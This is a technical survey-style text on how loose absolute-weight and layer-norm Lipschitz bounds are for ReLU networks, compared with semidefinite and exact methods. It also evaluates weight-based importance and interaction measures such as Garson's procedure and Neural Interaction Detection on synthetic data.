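Pintore and Després generated 1,000 ReLU networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 units, and 3 outputs, drawing every weight from a standard normal distribution. Networks with 16 hidden units have only 65,536 slope patterns, so they could compute $K$ itself. They divided each bound by the product of the same network's layer norms, using the $\ell^\infty$ norm.

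| | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K/K_*$ | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.277 |
| $K_4/K_*$ | 0.288 | 0.160 | 0.461 |
| $K_3/K_*$ | 0.546 | 0.290 | 0.802 |

The average $K_3$ is about 3.8 times the average formal constant, and the average $K_4$ is about twice it. Taking absolute values of the whole product therefore removes a little under half of the product of layer norms, but most of what remains comes from ignoring signs. $K_1$ averaged 0.454, so on these networks a method that multiplies norms but keeps some signs gave a tighter bound than $K_3$.

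A further bound, $K_2$, averaged 0.326. Virmaux and Scaman split each weight matrix into two factors and maximise over the slopes of one layer at a time. This lets them search each layer separately instead of searching all the patterns in the network at once, but a layer of 100 units still has $2^{100}$ patterns, so they approximate the maximum with a greedy search. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that the result may then fall below the true constant.

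These networks are small and untrained. $K_3$ should be looser in wider random networks, because ignoring signs inflates the bound more as width grows.

### Two encodings of one function

Pintore and Després compare the bounds with exact constants in deeper networks using a ReLU network that approximates $x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1. The network uses a hat function $g$, which rises from 0 to 1 at $x=\tfrac12$ and falls back to 0. Applying $g$ $r$ times in a row gives a sawtooth $g_r$ with slopes of size $2^r$, and successively subtracting $g_r/4^r$ from $x$ for $r=1,2,3,\dots$ gives increasingly close approximations to $x^2$. One extra unit per layer carries the running total.

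The hat function has more than one encoding. The first is

$$g(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(2x-1)-\text{ReLU}(1-2x),$$

and it gives these bounds:

| Hidden layers | Exact constant | $K_4$ | $K_3$ | $K_1$ | $K_*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3 | 3.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.875 | 4 | 6.9 | 33 |
| 6 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 7 | 66.0 | 2,049 |

$K_3$ equals the number of hidden layers plus 1, which follows from the path weights. Each hat has two paths with weights of size 2, so its absolute path weights add up to 4, while its slope has size 2. For the sawtooth $g_r$, the absolute path weights add up to $4^r$. Dividing by $4^r$ leaves 1 for each sawtooth, and the direct path from $x$ adds another 1. The true slopes add up to $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots$, which stays below 2 at any depth. The score of $x$ therefore becomes steadily looser with depth, but much more slowly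 than the layer-norm product does.

The second encoding is

$$g(x)=\text{ReLU}(2x)-\text{ReLU}(4x-2).$$

This encoding gives the same function between 0 and 1, but the absolute path weights of each hat sum to $2+4=6$. Sawtooth $g_r$ therefore contributes $(6/4)^r=1.5^r$, and $K_3$ for six hidden layers rises from 7 to about 32. Pintore and Després report that in this encoding $K_4$ grows linearly with depth instead of being exact, and every other bound grows exponentially.

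With one hidden layer, the formal constant can be too large because it counts activation patterns that never occur. In the first encoding, $x-g(x)/4$ has path weights of 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The two positive paths can be on together, so the formal and exact constants are both 1.5. In the second, the path weights are 1, −0.5 and 1. The formal constant is 2, which comes from turning on only the positive paths, but the unit on the negative path is always on when $4x-2$ is positive, so the pattern that would give a slope of 2 never occurs. Changing a network's weights can therefore make the score looser without changing the function the network computes on the inputs of interest.

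Pintore and Després built a similar network for the product $xy$, with both inputs between −1 and 1. All the bounds they could compute for it, even $K_4$, grew exponentially with depth. They tried two encodings, and the one with larger layers gave smaller bounds. They suggest that its symmetry is the reason, as with $x^2$.

### Rescaling turns the layer-norm product into $K_3$

The gap between 2,049 and 7 in the first encoding comes entirely from the arbitrary scale of each ReLU unit. Signs don't contribute to it, because neither bound takes them into account. Rescaling the units layer by layer, from the bottom up, can make the absolute incoming weights of every hidden unit add up to 1. Each hidden weight matrix then has an $\ell^\infty$ norm of 1, so the layer-norm product equals the norm of the rescaled output weights. This norm is $K_3$, because each output weight has absorbed the absolute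 weights of all the paths that lead to it from the inputs.

In the three-layer example, the absolute incoming weights of the second-layer units add up to 1.5 and 3. Rescaling these units multiplies the columns of the next matrix by 1.5 and 3, which makes its row sums 6 and 10.5. Rescaling the third-layer units in the same way turns the output weights into 6 and −21. The product of the layer norms falls from 36 to 27, which is $K_3$.

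Rescaling leaves $K_3$ unchanged, and $K_3$ never exceeds the layer-norm product, so no other rescaling can give a smaller product. In the $\ell^\infty$ norm, the sum of the input scores is therefore the smallest layer-norm product of any rescaled version of the ReLU network. A tighter bound has to use the signs of the weights or determine which slope patterns occur.

### Convolutional networks on handwritten digits

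Pintore and Després also trained three small convolutional networks on MNIST, each with and without an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. Each network has two convolutional layers, each followed by a pooling layer, and then two fully connected layers. Model A uses average pooling in the first pooling layer and max pooling in the second, model B uses max pooling in both, and model C is model B with twice as many filters and hidden units.

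The table uses the $\ell^1$ norm, which measures the largest total effect of a single pixel on the ten outputs, so it is the closest to a score for one unit. Pintore and Després tried two treatments of max-pooling, and the table reports values from the one that gave smaller bounds.

| Model | L2 penalty | $K_*$ | $K_3$ | $K_4$ | $K_3/K_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 2,172 | 802 | 235 | 3.4 |
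| A | 0.01 | 156 | 52 | 27 | 1.9 |
| B | none | 8,916 | 3,190 | 995 | 3.2 |
| B | 0.01 | 428 | 177 | 102 | 1.7 |
| C | none | 13,480 | 3,790 | 1,216 | 3.1 |
| C | 0.01 | 774 | 185 | 123 | 1.5 |

The exact constants are unknown, so the table gives only a minimum for how loose $K_3$ is. The formal constant is at most $K_4$, so $K_3$ is at least 3.1 to 3.4 times too large in the networks without a penalty. In the $\ell^\infty$ norm, the corresponding ratios are 3.9 to 4.2.

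The penalty lowered $K_3$ by a factor of 15 to 20 and brought it closer to $K_4$. Test accuracy fell slightly, from 97–98% to 95–97%. The smaller ratio of $K_3$ to $K_4$ doesn't prove that the bound became tighter, because $K_4$ may be far above the exact constant.

Kuang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that training can tighten a bound. They consider a deep network that has no activation functions and whose weight matrices multiply to the identity. Its exact constant is 1, and the smallest possible product of its layer norms is also 1. Many sets of weights compute the same function, so training with a penalty on the bound can move the weights towards a set for which the bound is tight.

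They tested this idea on MNIST by adding the layer-norm product to the training loss and adjusting the penalty's weight until the product met a target. They compared the results with networks whose layers satisfy a semidefinite bound by construction. At a target of 100, the penalised ReLU network reached a training loss of $1.5\times10^{-8}$, against $2.1\times10^{-8}$ for Sandwich, the best of the semidefinite designs at that target. At a target of 10, it did much worse, at $3.3\times10^{-3}$ against $4.4\times10^{-4}$. Test accuracy was between 98% and 99% for every method at every target. The experiment shows that a simple bound can be good enough for training when the target is loose. However, it tested the layer-norm product, not the absolute-weight score, and didn't measure how close the bound came to the exact constant.

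### Why exact computation is intractable

The formal constant is hard to compute even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit that is on adds a fixed list of numbers to the gradient, one per input. Computing the constant means choosing the set of units whose lists add up to the largest total, and whether a unit helps depends on which others are in the set. Wang and colleagues point out that the Euclidean version generalises Max-Cut, which asks how to divide a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. No known algorithm solves Max-Cut in polynomial time. Computing the exact constant also requires finding which patterns of on and off units some input produces.

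For a single hidden unit, the formal constant is easy to compute with one layer above the unit but hard with two. Suppose the unit feeds a layer of ReLUs with weight 1, these feed a second layer through a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ stacked on top of $-\mathbf{A}$, and all the output weights are 1. Let $\mathbf{s}$ list the slopes in the first of these layers. In the second layer, whichever copy of each row contributes positively can be active, so the unit's formal constant is the largest value of $\|\mathbf{A}\mathbf{s}\|_1$ over all $\mathbf{s}$ with entries 0 or 1. This is the whole-layer problem that Wang and colleagues proved MAXSNP-hard, so computing an exact formal constant for each unit is also intractable in general.

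### Semidefinite bounds

Fazlyab and colleagues use a property of activation functions that the score ignores: for a function with slopes between 0 and 1, the output moves in the same direction as the input and by no more. If a unit's input sum changes by $\Delta v$ and its activation by $\Delta s$, then

$$\Delta s\,(\Delta v-\Delta s)\ge0.$$

Their method, LipSDP, multiplies each unit's inequality by a nonnegative number and looks for multipliers that make the combined inequality imply a limit on the output's change. Take the earlier example $y=\text{ReLU}(3x)-\text{ReLU}(2x)$, in which $x$ has a score of 5. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes in the two ReLUs when $x$ changes by $t$. With multipliers 2 and 3,

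$$9t^2-(a-b)^2=2\,a(3t-a)+3\,b(2t-b)+(3t-a-b)^2+b^2.$$

The first two terms on the right are nonnegative because of the activation functions, and the others are squares. Therefore $|a-b|\le3|t|$. This bound of 3 equals the formal constant, but the exact constant is 1. LipSDP can't find the smaller value because its inequalities hold for every slope pattern and contain no biases.

Finding the best multipliers is a *semidefinite program*, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Such problems can be solved in polynomial time, but the matrix in LipSDP has a row for every input and hidden unit. Fazlyab and colleagues offer versions of different sizes. The smallest has one multiplier per layer, and in the largest the number of multipliers grows with the square of the number of hidden units. Wang and colleagues report that the largest version is flawed, because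 Pauli and colleagues showed that its bound can fall below the true constant. The version with one multiplier per unit is valid, and for one hidden layer its Euclidean bound is at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$ times the formal constant.

Later methods reduce the computation by using the fact that each layer interacts only with its neighbours. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split the large matrix condition into several smaller ones without losing accuracy. ECLipsE, by Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), computes a matrix at each layer that measures how large a change can be in each direction, then passes it to the next layer. This keeps information about direction that a single norm would lose. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that methods based on LipSDP are still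 far less scalable than the layer-norm product.

Wang and colleagues measured the gain with their semidefinite tool, GeoLIP, on fully connected MNIST networks. They computed $\ell^\infty$ bounds for one of the ten outputs and obtained a lower bound by evaluating the gradient at 200,000 random inputs.

| Network | Sampled lower bound | GeoLIP | Layer-norm product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 16 units | 175 | 185 | 579 |
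| 1 hidden layer of 256 units | 307 | 425 | 2,697 |
| 8 layers, 64 units per hidden layer | 1,131 | 8,327 | 82 million |

For the smallest network, trying every slope pattern gave a formal constant of 175.24, the same as the largest sampled gradient. The exact constant lies between the two, so it is also 175.24, and allowing impossible slope patterns does not loosen the bound for this trained network. For the deepest network, the layer-norm product is between about 10,000 and 73,000 times the exact constant. GeoLIP took about 28 seconds per output on the smallest network and 330 seconds on the deepest. The comparison did not include the absolute-weight product. The order of the bounds places $K_3$ between 175 and 579 for the smallest network, but the corresponding range for the deepest is too wide to be useful.

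Not all of the gain from semidefinite programming requires semidefinite programming. Kuang and colleagues trained a ReLU network on MNIST with two hidden layers of 100 units and computed Euclidean bounds for it:

| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-norm product | 26.78 | negligible |
| Layer-norm product after optimal rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

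Rescaling accounts for 54% of the gap between the simplest bound and ECLipsE. Kuang and colleagues report that the remaining gap nearly disappears in other settings, such as when an adaptive optimiser trains the network. These results again concern the layer-norm product, whose rescaled version is the Euclidean counterpart of $K_3$. Rescaling can't improve the scores of the inputs.

### Exact search and local bounds

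A method that takes biases into account can get below the formal constant. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, each with a fixed slope pattern, and its exact constant is the largest gradient in any region. *ExLipBaB* (2026) searches these regions by *branch and bound*. It computes an upper bound on the gradient over a large part of the input space, splits the part with the highest bound into smaller parts, and repeats. It can discard a part once that part's bound is below a gradient already found. This avoids checking every region one by one, but the running time can still grow exponentially with network size.

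Local methods avoid the hardest cases by limiting the inputs. In 2022 work on local Lipschitz constants, Shi and colleagues use *bound propagation*, which tracks the range of possible values through the network layer by layer. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input stays positive over the whole range and slope 0 if its input stays negative, so the slope is uncertain only for the remaining ReLUs.

The three-layer example shows what the local method can add to a unit's score. Both first-layer activations start at 1, and removing unit 1 lowers its activation to 0. During this change, one sum entering the second layer stays between 0.5 and 1.5 and the other between 1 and 2, so both units there stay on. The second unit of the third layer also stays on, but the sum entering the first can be anywhere from −1 to 2. If that unit's slope is $t$, the gradient with respect to unit 1 is $4+3t$, which lies between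 4 and 7. Removing unit 1 must therefore change the output by between 4 and 7. The actual change is 6, and the bound from the score is 11. Unlike the score, the local method also gives a lower bound here, so it can prove that a unit matters.

However, the result applies only to the chosen range. Kuang and colleagues note that bound propagation becomes uninformative over a large set of inputs, because more and more units could be either on or off. But for a small enough range, an algorithm can compute the constant to any accuracy in polynomial time.

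Work from 2026 combines these approaches. Xu and Sivaranjani extend ECLipsE to local constants in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. Kuang and colleagues report that Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler add an exponential-time search to semidefinite programming to reduce the looseness caused by dead units and biases.

The survey *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) covers the usual estimation methods and analyzes multi-head self-attention in transformers. The transformer bounds of Newhouse and colleagues are also for whole networks, but it isn't clear how loose they are without an exact constant or a tighter bound to compare them with.

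### Looseness for single units

The measurements by Pintore and Després, Wang and colleagues, and Kuang and colleagues all give one number per network. The ranking of hidden units depends on how the looseness varies within a layer, and a single number can't show this. Consider a layer of two units with

$$y=\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2)-\text{ReLU}(h_1-h_2).$$

Both units have a score of 2. If $s$ and $t$ are the slopes of the two ReLUs, the gradients are $s-t$ for $h_1$ and $s+t$ for $h_2$, so the worst-case sensitivities are 1 and 2. The score is too large by a factor of 2 for the first unit and exact for the second. For the whole layer, $K_3$ is 4, but the exact $\ell^\infty$ constant is 2 because $|s-t|+|s+t|$ never exceeds 2. A reader can't tell from the whole-layer ratio of 2 which unit's score is loose.

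That ratio can also overstate how loose the scores typically are. The sum of the two units' worst-case sensitivities is 3, which is closer to $K_3$ than the layer's exact constant is. Different units can reach their steepest gradients under different slope patterns, while the layer's constant must use one pattern for all of them. For a network with one output, the sum of a layer's scores divided by the sum of its units' exact constants therefore never exceeds the ratio of $K_3$ to the layer's exact constant.

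The tools above are nearly enough to measure how loose each unit's score is. The single-unit version of $K_4$ gives a tighter upper bound for every unit in a layer at once. The first hidden layer in Tsang and colleagues' main architecture has three hidden layers above it, so this takes eight matrix products. Combining these upper bounds with lower bounds from sampled gradients would give a range for each unit's worst-case sensitivity, and therefore for how loose its score is.

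## Tests on data whose true structure is known

Researchers can test rankings on simulated data without computing exact constants. When they generate the data from a formula, they know which inputs matter and which act jointly, so they can check whether a ranking built from products of weights recovers that structure. As before, calculations without a named source are new.

### Garson's measure of input importance

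Garson's 1991 procedure ranks the inputs of a network with one hidden layer. It divides each hidden unit's importance among the inputs in proportion to the absolute values of their weights, then adds up each input's shares. Let $w_{ji}$ be the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, and $v_j$ the weight from that unit to the output. Published versions of the procedure differ in how they use $v_j$. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021) gives the importance of input $i$ as

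$$c_i=\sum_j\frac{|w_{ji}\,v_j|}{\sum_k|w_{jk}\,v_j|}.$$

The output weight $v_j$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, as *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* shows. A hidden unit with almost no effect on the output therefore counts as much as the most influential one. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* instead multiplies each unit's shares by $|v_j|$, so the output weights still affect the result.

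The absolute-weight score of an input is $\sum_j|v_j||w_{ji}|$, with no division into shares. The *connection weights* method of Olden and Jackson also omits this division but keeps the signs, giving $\sum_j v_jw_{ji}$.

These four measures can give different results for a very small network. For example, hidden unit A might have weights 3 and 1 from two inputs and output weight 2, while unit B has input weights 4 and 12 and output weight −1.

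| Measure | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Garson, output weights cancel | 50% | 50% |
| Garson, output weights kept | 58% | 42% |
| Absolute-weight score | 10 | 14 |
| Connection weights | 2 | −10 |

If the units are ReLUs, the version of Garson's procedure that keeps the output weights also depends on the arbitrary scale of each unit. Dividing unit B's incoming weights by 4 and multiplying its output weight by 4 leaves the network's function unchanged but changes this version's percentages to 42% and 58%. The other three measures stay the same. Testing Garson's procedure therefore doesn't test the absolute-weight score, although both ignore signs.

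### Signed products against absolute ones

In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance in artificial neural networks*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) simulated data with numerical relationships they had defined, then measured how closely each method's ranking of the inputs by importance matched the true ranking. A paper from the previous year had compared eight methods on an ecological dataset, where nobody knew the variables' true importance.

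The connection weights method had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, while the other methods ranged from 0.28 to 0.74. It was the only one that consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. The others identified only the most important few, or none. Garson's procedure came last, even though it was the method ecologists used most.

Keeping the signs can help because the signed sum is the exact gradient when every activation function has slope 1. It is also nearly proportional to the gradient in a nonlinear network whose units all have similar slopes.

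The signed sum can miss an important input when the hidden units' slopes differ. The function $|x|=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$ has path weights 1 and −1, so the connection weights method gives $x$ an importance of 0. The absolute-weight score is 2, and the true worst-case sensitivity is 1. Olden and colleagues conclude that their comparison generalises to other data, but signed products should have the greatest advantage when relationships are close to linear.

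Later authors have been more cautious. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors from multi-omic* uses connection weights in a network trained on gene activity and blood pressure, but notes that no importance measure for neural networks is a gold standard. The weights gave relatively high importance to genes that earlier blood-pressure research had replicated. This is encouraging, but it is a weaker test than a simulation because the true importance of the other genes is unknown.

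### Neural Interaction Detection

Tsang and colleagues devised the hidden-unit score for *Neural Interaction Detection* (NID), a method that detects interactions between features. Features interact when their joint effect cannot be written as a sum of functions that each omit one of them. In $x_1x_2+\sin(x_2+x_3+x_4)$, for example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact, and so do $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$, but $x_1$ and $x_3$ do not.

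NID relies on a result from Tsang and colleagues, who prove that for any interaction in the network's output, some hidden unit receives signals from all the interacting features. If no such unit existed, the output would be a sum of functions that each lacked one of the features. In a fully connected network, almost every unit receives signals from every feature, so NID measures how strongly the features connect to the same unit.

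For a set of features $\mathcal I$ and a unit $i$ in the first hidden layer, the strength is

$$\omega_i(\mathcal I)=z_i^{(1)}\,\min_{k\in\mathcal I}\big|W^{(1)}_{i,k}\big|.$$

The minimum measures how strongly the unit combines the features, and the score $z_i^{(1)}$ measures how much of the result can reach the output. Adding these strengths over all first-layer units gives the total for a pair of features.

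Suppose a network has three inputs and two first-layer units. Unit 1 has incoming weights 3, −2 and 0.1 and a score of 2. Unit 2 has incoming weights 0.2, 1 and −4 and a score of 1.5.

| Pair | From unit 1 | From unit 2 | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $2\times2=4$ | $1.5\times0.2=0.3$ | 4.3 |
| 2 and 3 | $2\times0.1=0.2$ | $1.5\times1=1.5$ | 1.7 |
| 1 and 3 | $2\times0.1=0.2$ | $1.5\times0.2=0.3$ | 0.5 |

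Rescaling a ReLU unit changes its score but not these strengths. Multiplying unit 1's incoming weights by 10 raises its smallest relevant weight for inputs 1 and 2 from 2 to 20, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 lowers its score from 2 to 0.2, so their product is still 4. The score alone would now rank unit 1 below unit 2. NID avoids this weakness by combining the score with the incoming weights.

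For larger sets of features, testing every subset would take too long, so at each unit NID sorts the features by absolute weight and considers only the top two, the top three, and so on. In the example, the candidates from unit 1 are features 1 and 2, with strength 4, and all three features, with strength 0.2. With 30 features and 140 units, there are at most 4,060 candidates, compared with more than a billion possible subsets.

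Tsang and colleagues decide how many candidate interactions to keep by fitting a separate additive model, with one small network for each feature and one for each chosen interaction. They add interactions from the top of the ranking until the model predicts as well as the network the ranking came from.

### Why the minimum

Tsang and colleagues wanted a strength that is 0 if any of the features has weight 0, never falls when a weight grows, and responds less to changes in the larger weights. They tried six kinds of average, and the minimum recovered the most true interactions before the first false one.

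An appendix gives a theoretical reason for using the smaller absolute weight to measure the strength of an interaction between two features. It approximates $\text{ReLU}(\alpha_1x_1+\alpha_2x_2)$ by a quadratic function for inputs between −1 and 1 and takes the coefficient of $x_1x_2$ as the true strength. This coefficient is always between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller absolute weight. When both weights are 1, it is 0.6. Raising one weight to 10 increases it only to about 0.75, while raising both to 10 increases it to 6.

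The approximation leaves out the bias, even though a bias can remove an interaction. For inputs between −1 and 1, the unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+3)$ is always on, so it outputs $x_1+x_2+3$ and its inputs don't interact. Its NID strength is still the same as it would be without the bias.

NID's strength is nevertheless an upper bound on the size of an interaction in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Define the joint effect of raising $x_1$ by $a$ and $x_2$ by $b$ as

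$$J=f(x_1+a,x_2+b)-f(x_1+a,x_2)-f(x_1,x_2+b)+f(x_1,x_2),$$

with the other inputs fixed. This is 0 if the two features do not interact. It is also the difference between two effects of changing $x_2$, one at each value of $x_1$. Inside a ReLU unit with incoming weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, both effects have the same sign and a size of at most $|w_2b|$, so they differ by at most $|w_2b|$. Exchanging the features gives a limit of $|w_1a|$. If $a$ and $b$ have size at most 1, the unit's joint effect is therefore at most $\min(|w_1|,|w_2|)$. Multiplying by the absolute output weight and summing over units gives

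$$|J|\le\sum_i z_i^{(1)}\min\big(|W^{(1)}_{i,1}|,|W^{(1)}_{i,2}|\big).$$

The right-hand side is the pair's NID strength.

This guarantee fails with more hidden layers, because features can also combine in a later layer. An example is the network with $h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1)$, $h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $y=\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-1)$. Raising either input alone from 0 to 1 leaves $y$ at 0, but raising both increases it to 1, so the joint effect is 1. The NID strength is 0, because each first-layer unit receives only one of the inputs. Tsang and colleagues restrict the search to the first layer for speed and rely on their experiments to show that this is sufficient.

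### Results on ten synthetic functions

The main test uses ten formulas, F1 to F10, each with ten inputs and a mixture of pairwise and larger interactions. Tsang and colleagues generated 30,000 points from each formula and split them equally between training, validation and testing. They trained their main architecture, which has four hidden layers of ReLUs, with an L1 penalty. This penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the absolute weights to the training loss, which pushes many weights towards 0.

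Two versions of the network were trained. One was plain, and the other had an extra small network for each input, whose output was added to the main network's output. The extra networks are meant to capture the inputs' separate effects, which the main network might otherwise represent as false interactions between inputs.

Each result is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair of features that interact ranks above a randomly chosen pair that don't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Additive Groves, the strongest baseline, compares tree-based models that are allowed to use a particular interaction with ones that aren't. RuleFit uses average predictions as two features vary, ANOVA runs significance tests on a linear model with interaction terms, and hierarchical lasso selects pairwise terms in a regression.

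| Method | F5 | F6 | F7 | Average over F1–F10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NID, plain network | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| NID, with single-feature networks | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Additive Groves | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| RuleFit | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| ANOVA | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Hierarchical lasso | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

NID's lead over Additive Groves depends heavily on F5 and F6. On the other eight functions, Additive Groves and NID with single-feature networks both average 0.93, and NID with the plain network averages 0.91. However, NID was orders of magnitude faster in Tsang and colleagues' runtime comparison.

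The failure on F6 came from the single-feature networks. F6 contains $\sqrt{x_8^2+x_9^2+x_{10}^2}$, which is close to a sum of three parabolas when at least one of these inputs is near −1 or 1. The single-feature networks learned the parabolas, which left little of the interaction for the main network to learn. F6 has eight true pairs, three of which come from this term. If NID ranked the other five above every false pair, an AUC of 0.70 means these three ranked above only 20% of the false pairs on average, which is worse than chance.

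NID can therefore miss an interaction in the data because the network has not learned it as an interaction. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) separates the detection method's errors from the fitted model's by running each test twice, on the true function and on a model fitted to noisy samples. Errors on the true function can come only from the detection method. NID is computed from a network's weights, so an equivalent to the test on the true function would require a hand-built network whose interactions are known.

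F7 is hard for a different reason. Nine of its 14 true pairs come only from the term $-1/(1+(x_4x_5x_6x_7x_8)^2)$. The squared product averages $(1/3)^5\approx0.004$, so this term is almost always close to −1. A method that ranked the other five pairs perfectly and these nine at random would have an AUC of 0.68. NID and Additive Groves both do better than that, and they may fall short of 1 more because of the function than because of either method.

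### Harder tests and limitations

In a test with 1,000 inputs, 10,000 samples and 950 true pairs, NID reached an AUC of 0.984. With almost 500,000 possible pairs, even this high AUC means that a true pair had, on average, about 8,000 false pairs ranked above it. A few badly ranked true pairs could account for much of that average, so the top of the list may still have been accurate.

NID did much worse than Shooter, a method designed to find products of features. The data had 200 inputs and interactions of two to five features. Shooter found at least 96% of the true interactions at every size, while NID found between 19% and 30%. Tsang and colleagues explain that NID's candidates at different sizes are always subsets or supersets of one another, and the true interactions in this test did not follow that pattern. Shooter also had the advantage of assuming the correct form of interaction.

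Tsang and colleagues also report that NID often mistakes several overlapping pairs for one larger interaction. Their example is $x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3$, which contains only pairs. It can be rewritten as

$$\tfrac12\big[(x_1+x_2+x_3)^2-x_1^2-x_2^2-x_3^2\big],$$

so a network can learn it with units that weight all three inputs equally. These units look just like units that produce a genuine three-way interaction, and NID can't tell the difference from their incoming weights and scores. Correlated features can also lead NID to report false interactions or miss real ones, a problem that it shares with other methods.

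Tsang and colleagues measured how much the selected interactions improved an additive model's predictions on four real datasets, where the true interactions are unknown. On California house prices, adding two interactions closed 99% of the gap between the additive model and the full network, and the top one was between longitude and latitude. The figure was 101% on a letter-recognition dataset, but the single interaction selected there included all 16 features. This let the additive model use every feature jointly, so its success is weak evidence that the ranking is accurate.

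### How much the score contributes

NID's results are only indirect evidence about the absolute-weight score. NID's interaction strength combines the score with the incoming weights, and the incoming weights alone may identify most interactions. If a unit has large weights from inputs 1 and 2 and near-zero weights from the others, those weights identify the pair whatever the unit's score. If all the scores in a layer were equal, as they nearly are in a wide random network, NID would rank pairs by their incoming weights alone.

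Tsang and colleagues compared different ways to average the incoming weights but always multiplied the result by the same score. In their appendices, they vary the regularisation, the number of inputs and the competing methods, but never replace the score with another measure of influence. A direct test would keep the trained networks and replace each unit's score with its average gradient, its contribution on data, the signed product of the weights above it, or a constant. If the AUC barely changed, the score would explain little of NID's success.

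The training penalty makes this test more important. Rescaling a ReLU unit by $c$ leaves the network's predictions unchanged but changes the unit's part of an L1 penalty from $A+B$ to $cA+B/c$, where $A$ and $B$ are the sums of its absolute incoming and outgoing weights. At a minimum of the penalised loss, $A$ must therefore equal $B$. With one hidden layer and one output, $B$ is the unit's score, so the score equals $A$ and adds no information to the incoming weights. In a deeper network, the score also depends on later layers, so it can add some. Tsang and colleagues stopped training early to avoid overfitting, so their networks may not have reached this balance.

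The penalty may also explain how a loose bound can rank units well. A unit's score is at least its worst-case sensitivity, so a less sensitive unit can outscore a more sensitive one only if its score overstates its own sensitivity by a factor greater than the ratio of the two sensitivities. If training leaves a useful unit with a sensitivity of 2 and shrinks an irrelevant unit's sensitivity to 0.01, the irrelevant unit's score would have to be more than 200 times too large to reverse the order. Detecting interactions mainly requires separating useful units from irrelevant ones, so a penalty that widens the gap between their sensitivities makes a loose bound less harmful.

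Shrinking the weights can also make the score tighter by reducing the number of important paths. If a unit has $k$ paths of equal size and random sign, its score is about $\sqrt k$ times the typical size of their signed sum. Going from 100 important paths to 4 lowers this ratio from 10 to 2.

Weights don't seem to need to be exactly 0. In an appendix, Tsang and colleagues compared L1 with an L2 penalty, which shrinks weights but rarely makes them 0, and with four penalties that act on groups of weights. The average AUC was 0.94 for both L1 and L2, and between 0.93 and 0.95 for the others. This fits Pintore and Després's earlier finding that an L2 penalty brought the absolute-weight bound closer to a tighter one. However, every network in the comparison was trained with a penalty, so it doesn't show how much regularisation helps.

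### Later comparisons

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, tested whether NID can rank interactions by strength. They introduced *Integrated Hessians*, which measures how the effect of one feature depends on another by adding up second derivatives along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. In their simulated data, all ten pairs of the five inputs interacted, with coefficients ranging in size from 10 down to 1. They trained tanh networks with two hidden layers on this data and compared each method's ranking of the pairs with the true one.

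| Method | Rank correlation, products | Rank correlation, minima and maxima |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shapley Interaction Index | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Second derivatives at the inputs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| NID | 0.855 | 0.878 |
| Contextual Decomposition | 0.794 | −0.285 |

The three methods with perfect rankings all use the network's behaviour on data, while NID uses only its weights. NID's correlations correspond to a typical error of about one and a half places in a list of ten. That would often be accurate enough to find the strongest pairs, but NID's strengths seem less reliable as measurements. Every pair mattered in this test, so training had no irrelevant units to suppress. The tanh units could also have made the score loose by saturating.

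Janizek and colleagues also ran a test with 10 inputs and 20 interacting pairs. They replaced interactions with noise in the order each method ranked them, retrained the network each time, and measured how quickly the error rose. The error rose faster with Integrated Hessians' rankings than with NID's for all five kinds of interaction they tried. The comparison favours methods that can rank interactions separately for each data point, whereas NID gives one ranking for the whole dataset.

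NID also has a theoretical weakness, which is that it can give different answers for networks that compute the same function. In an example from Tsang and colleagues, $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\text{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$ has an NID strength of 2, even though the interactions in its two terms cancel and leave $x_1+x_2$. For inputs between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x_1+1)+\text{ReLU}(x_2+1)-2$ computes the same sum with a strength of 0. Tsang and colleagues consider exact cancellation very unlikely in a trained network, although partial cancellation would also make the strength too large.

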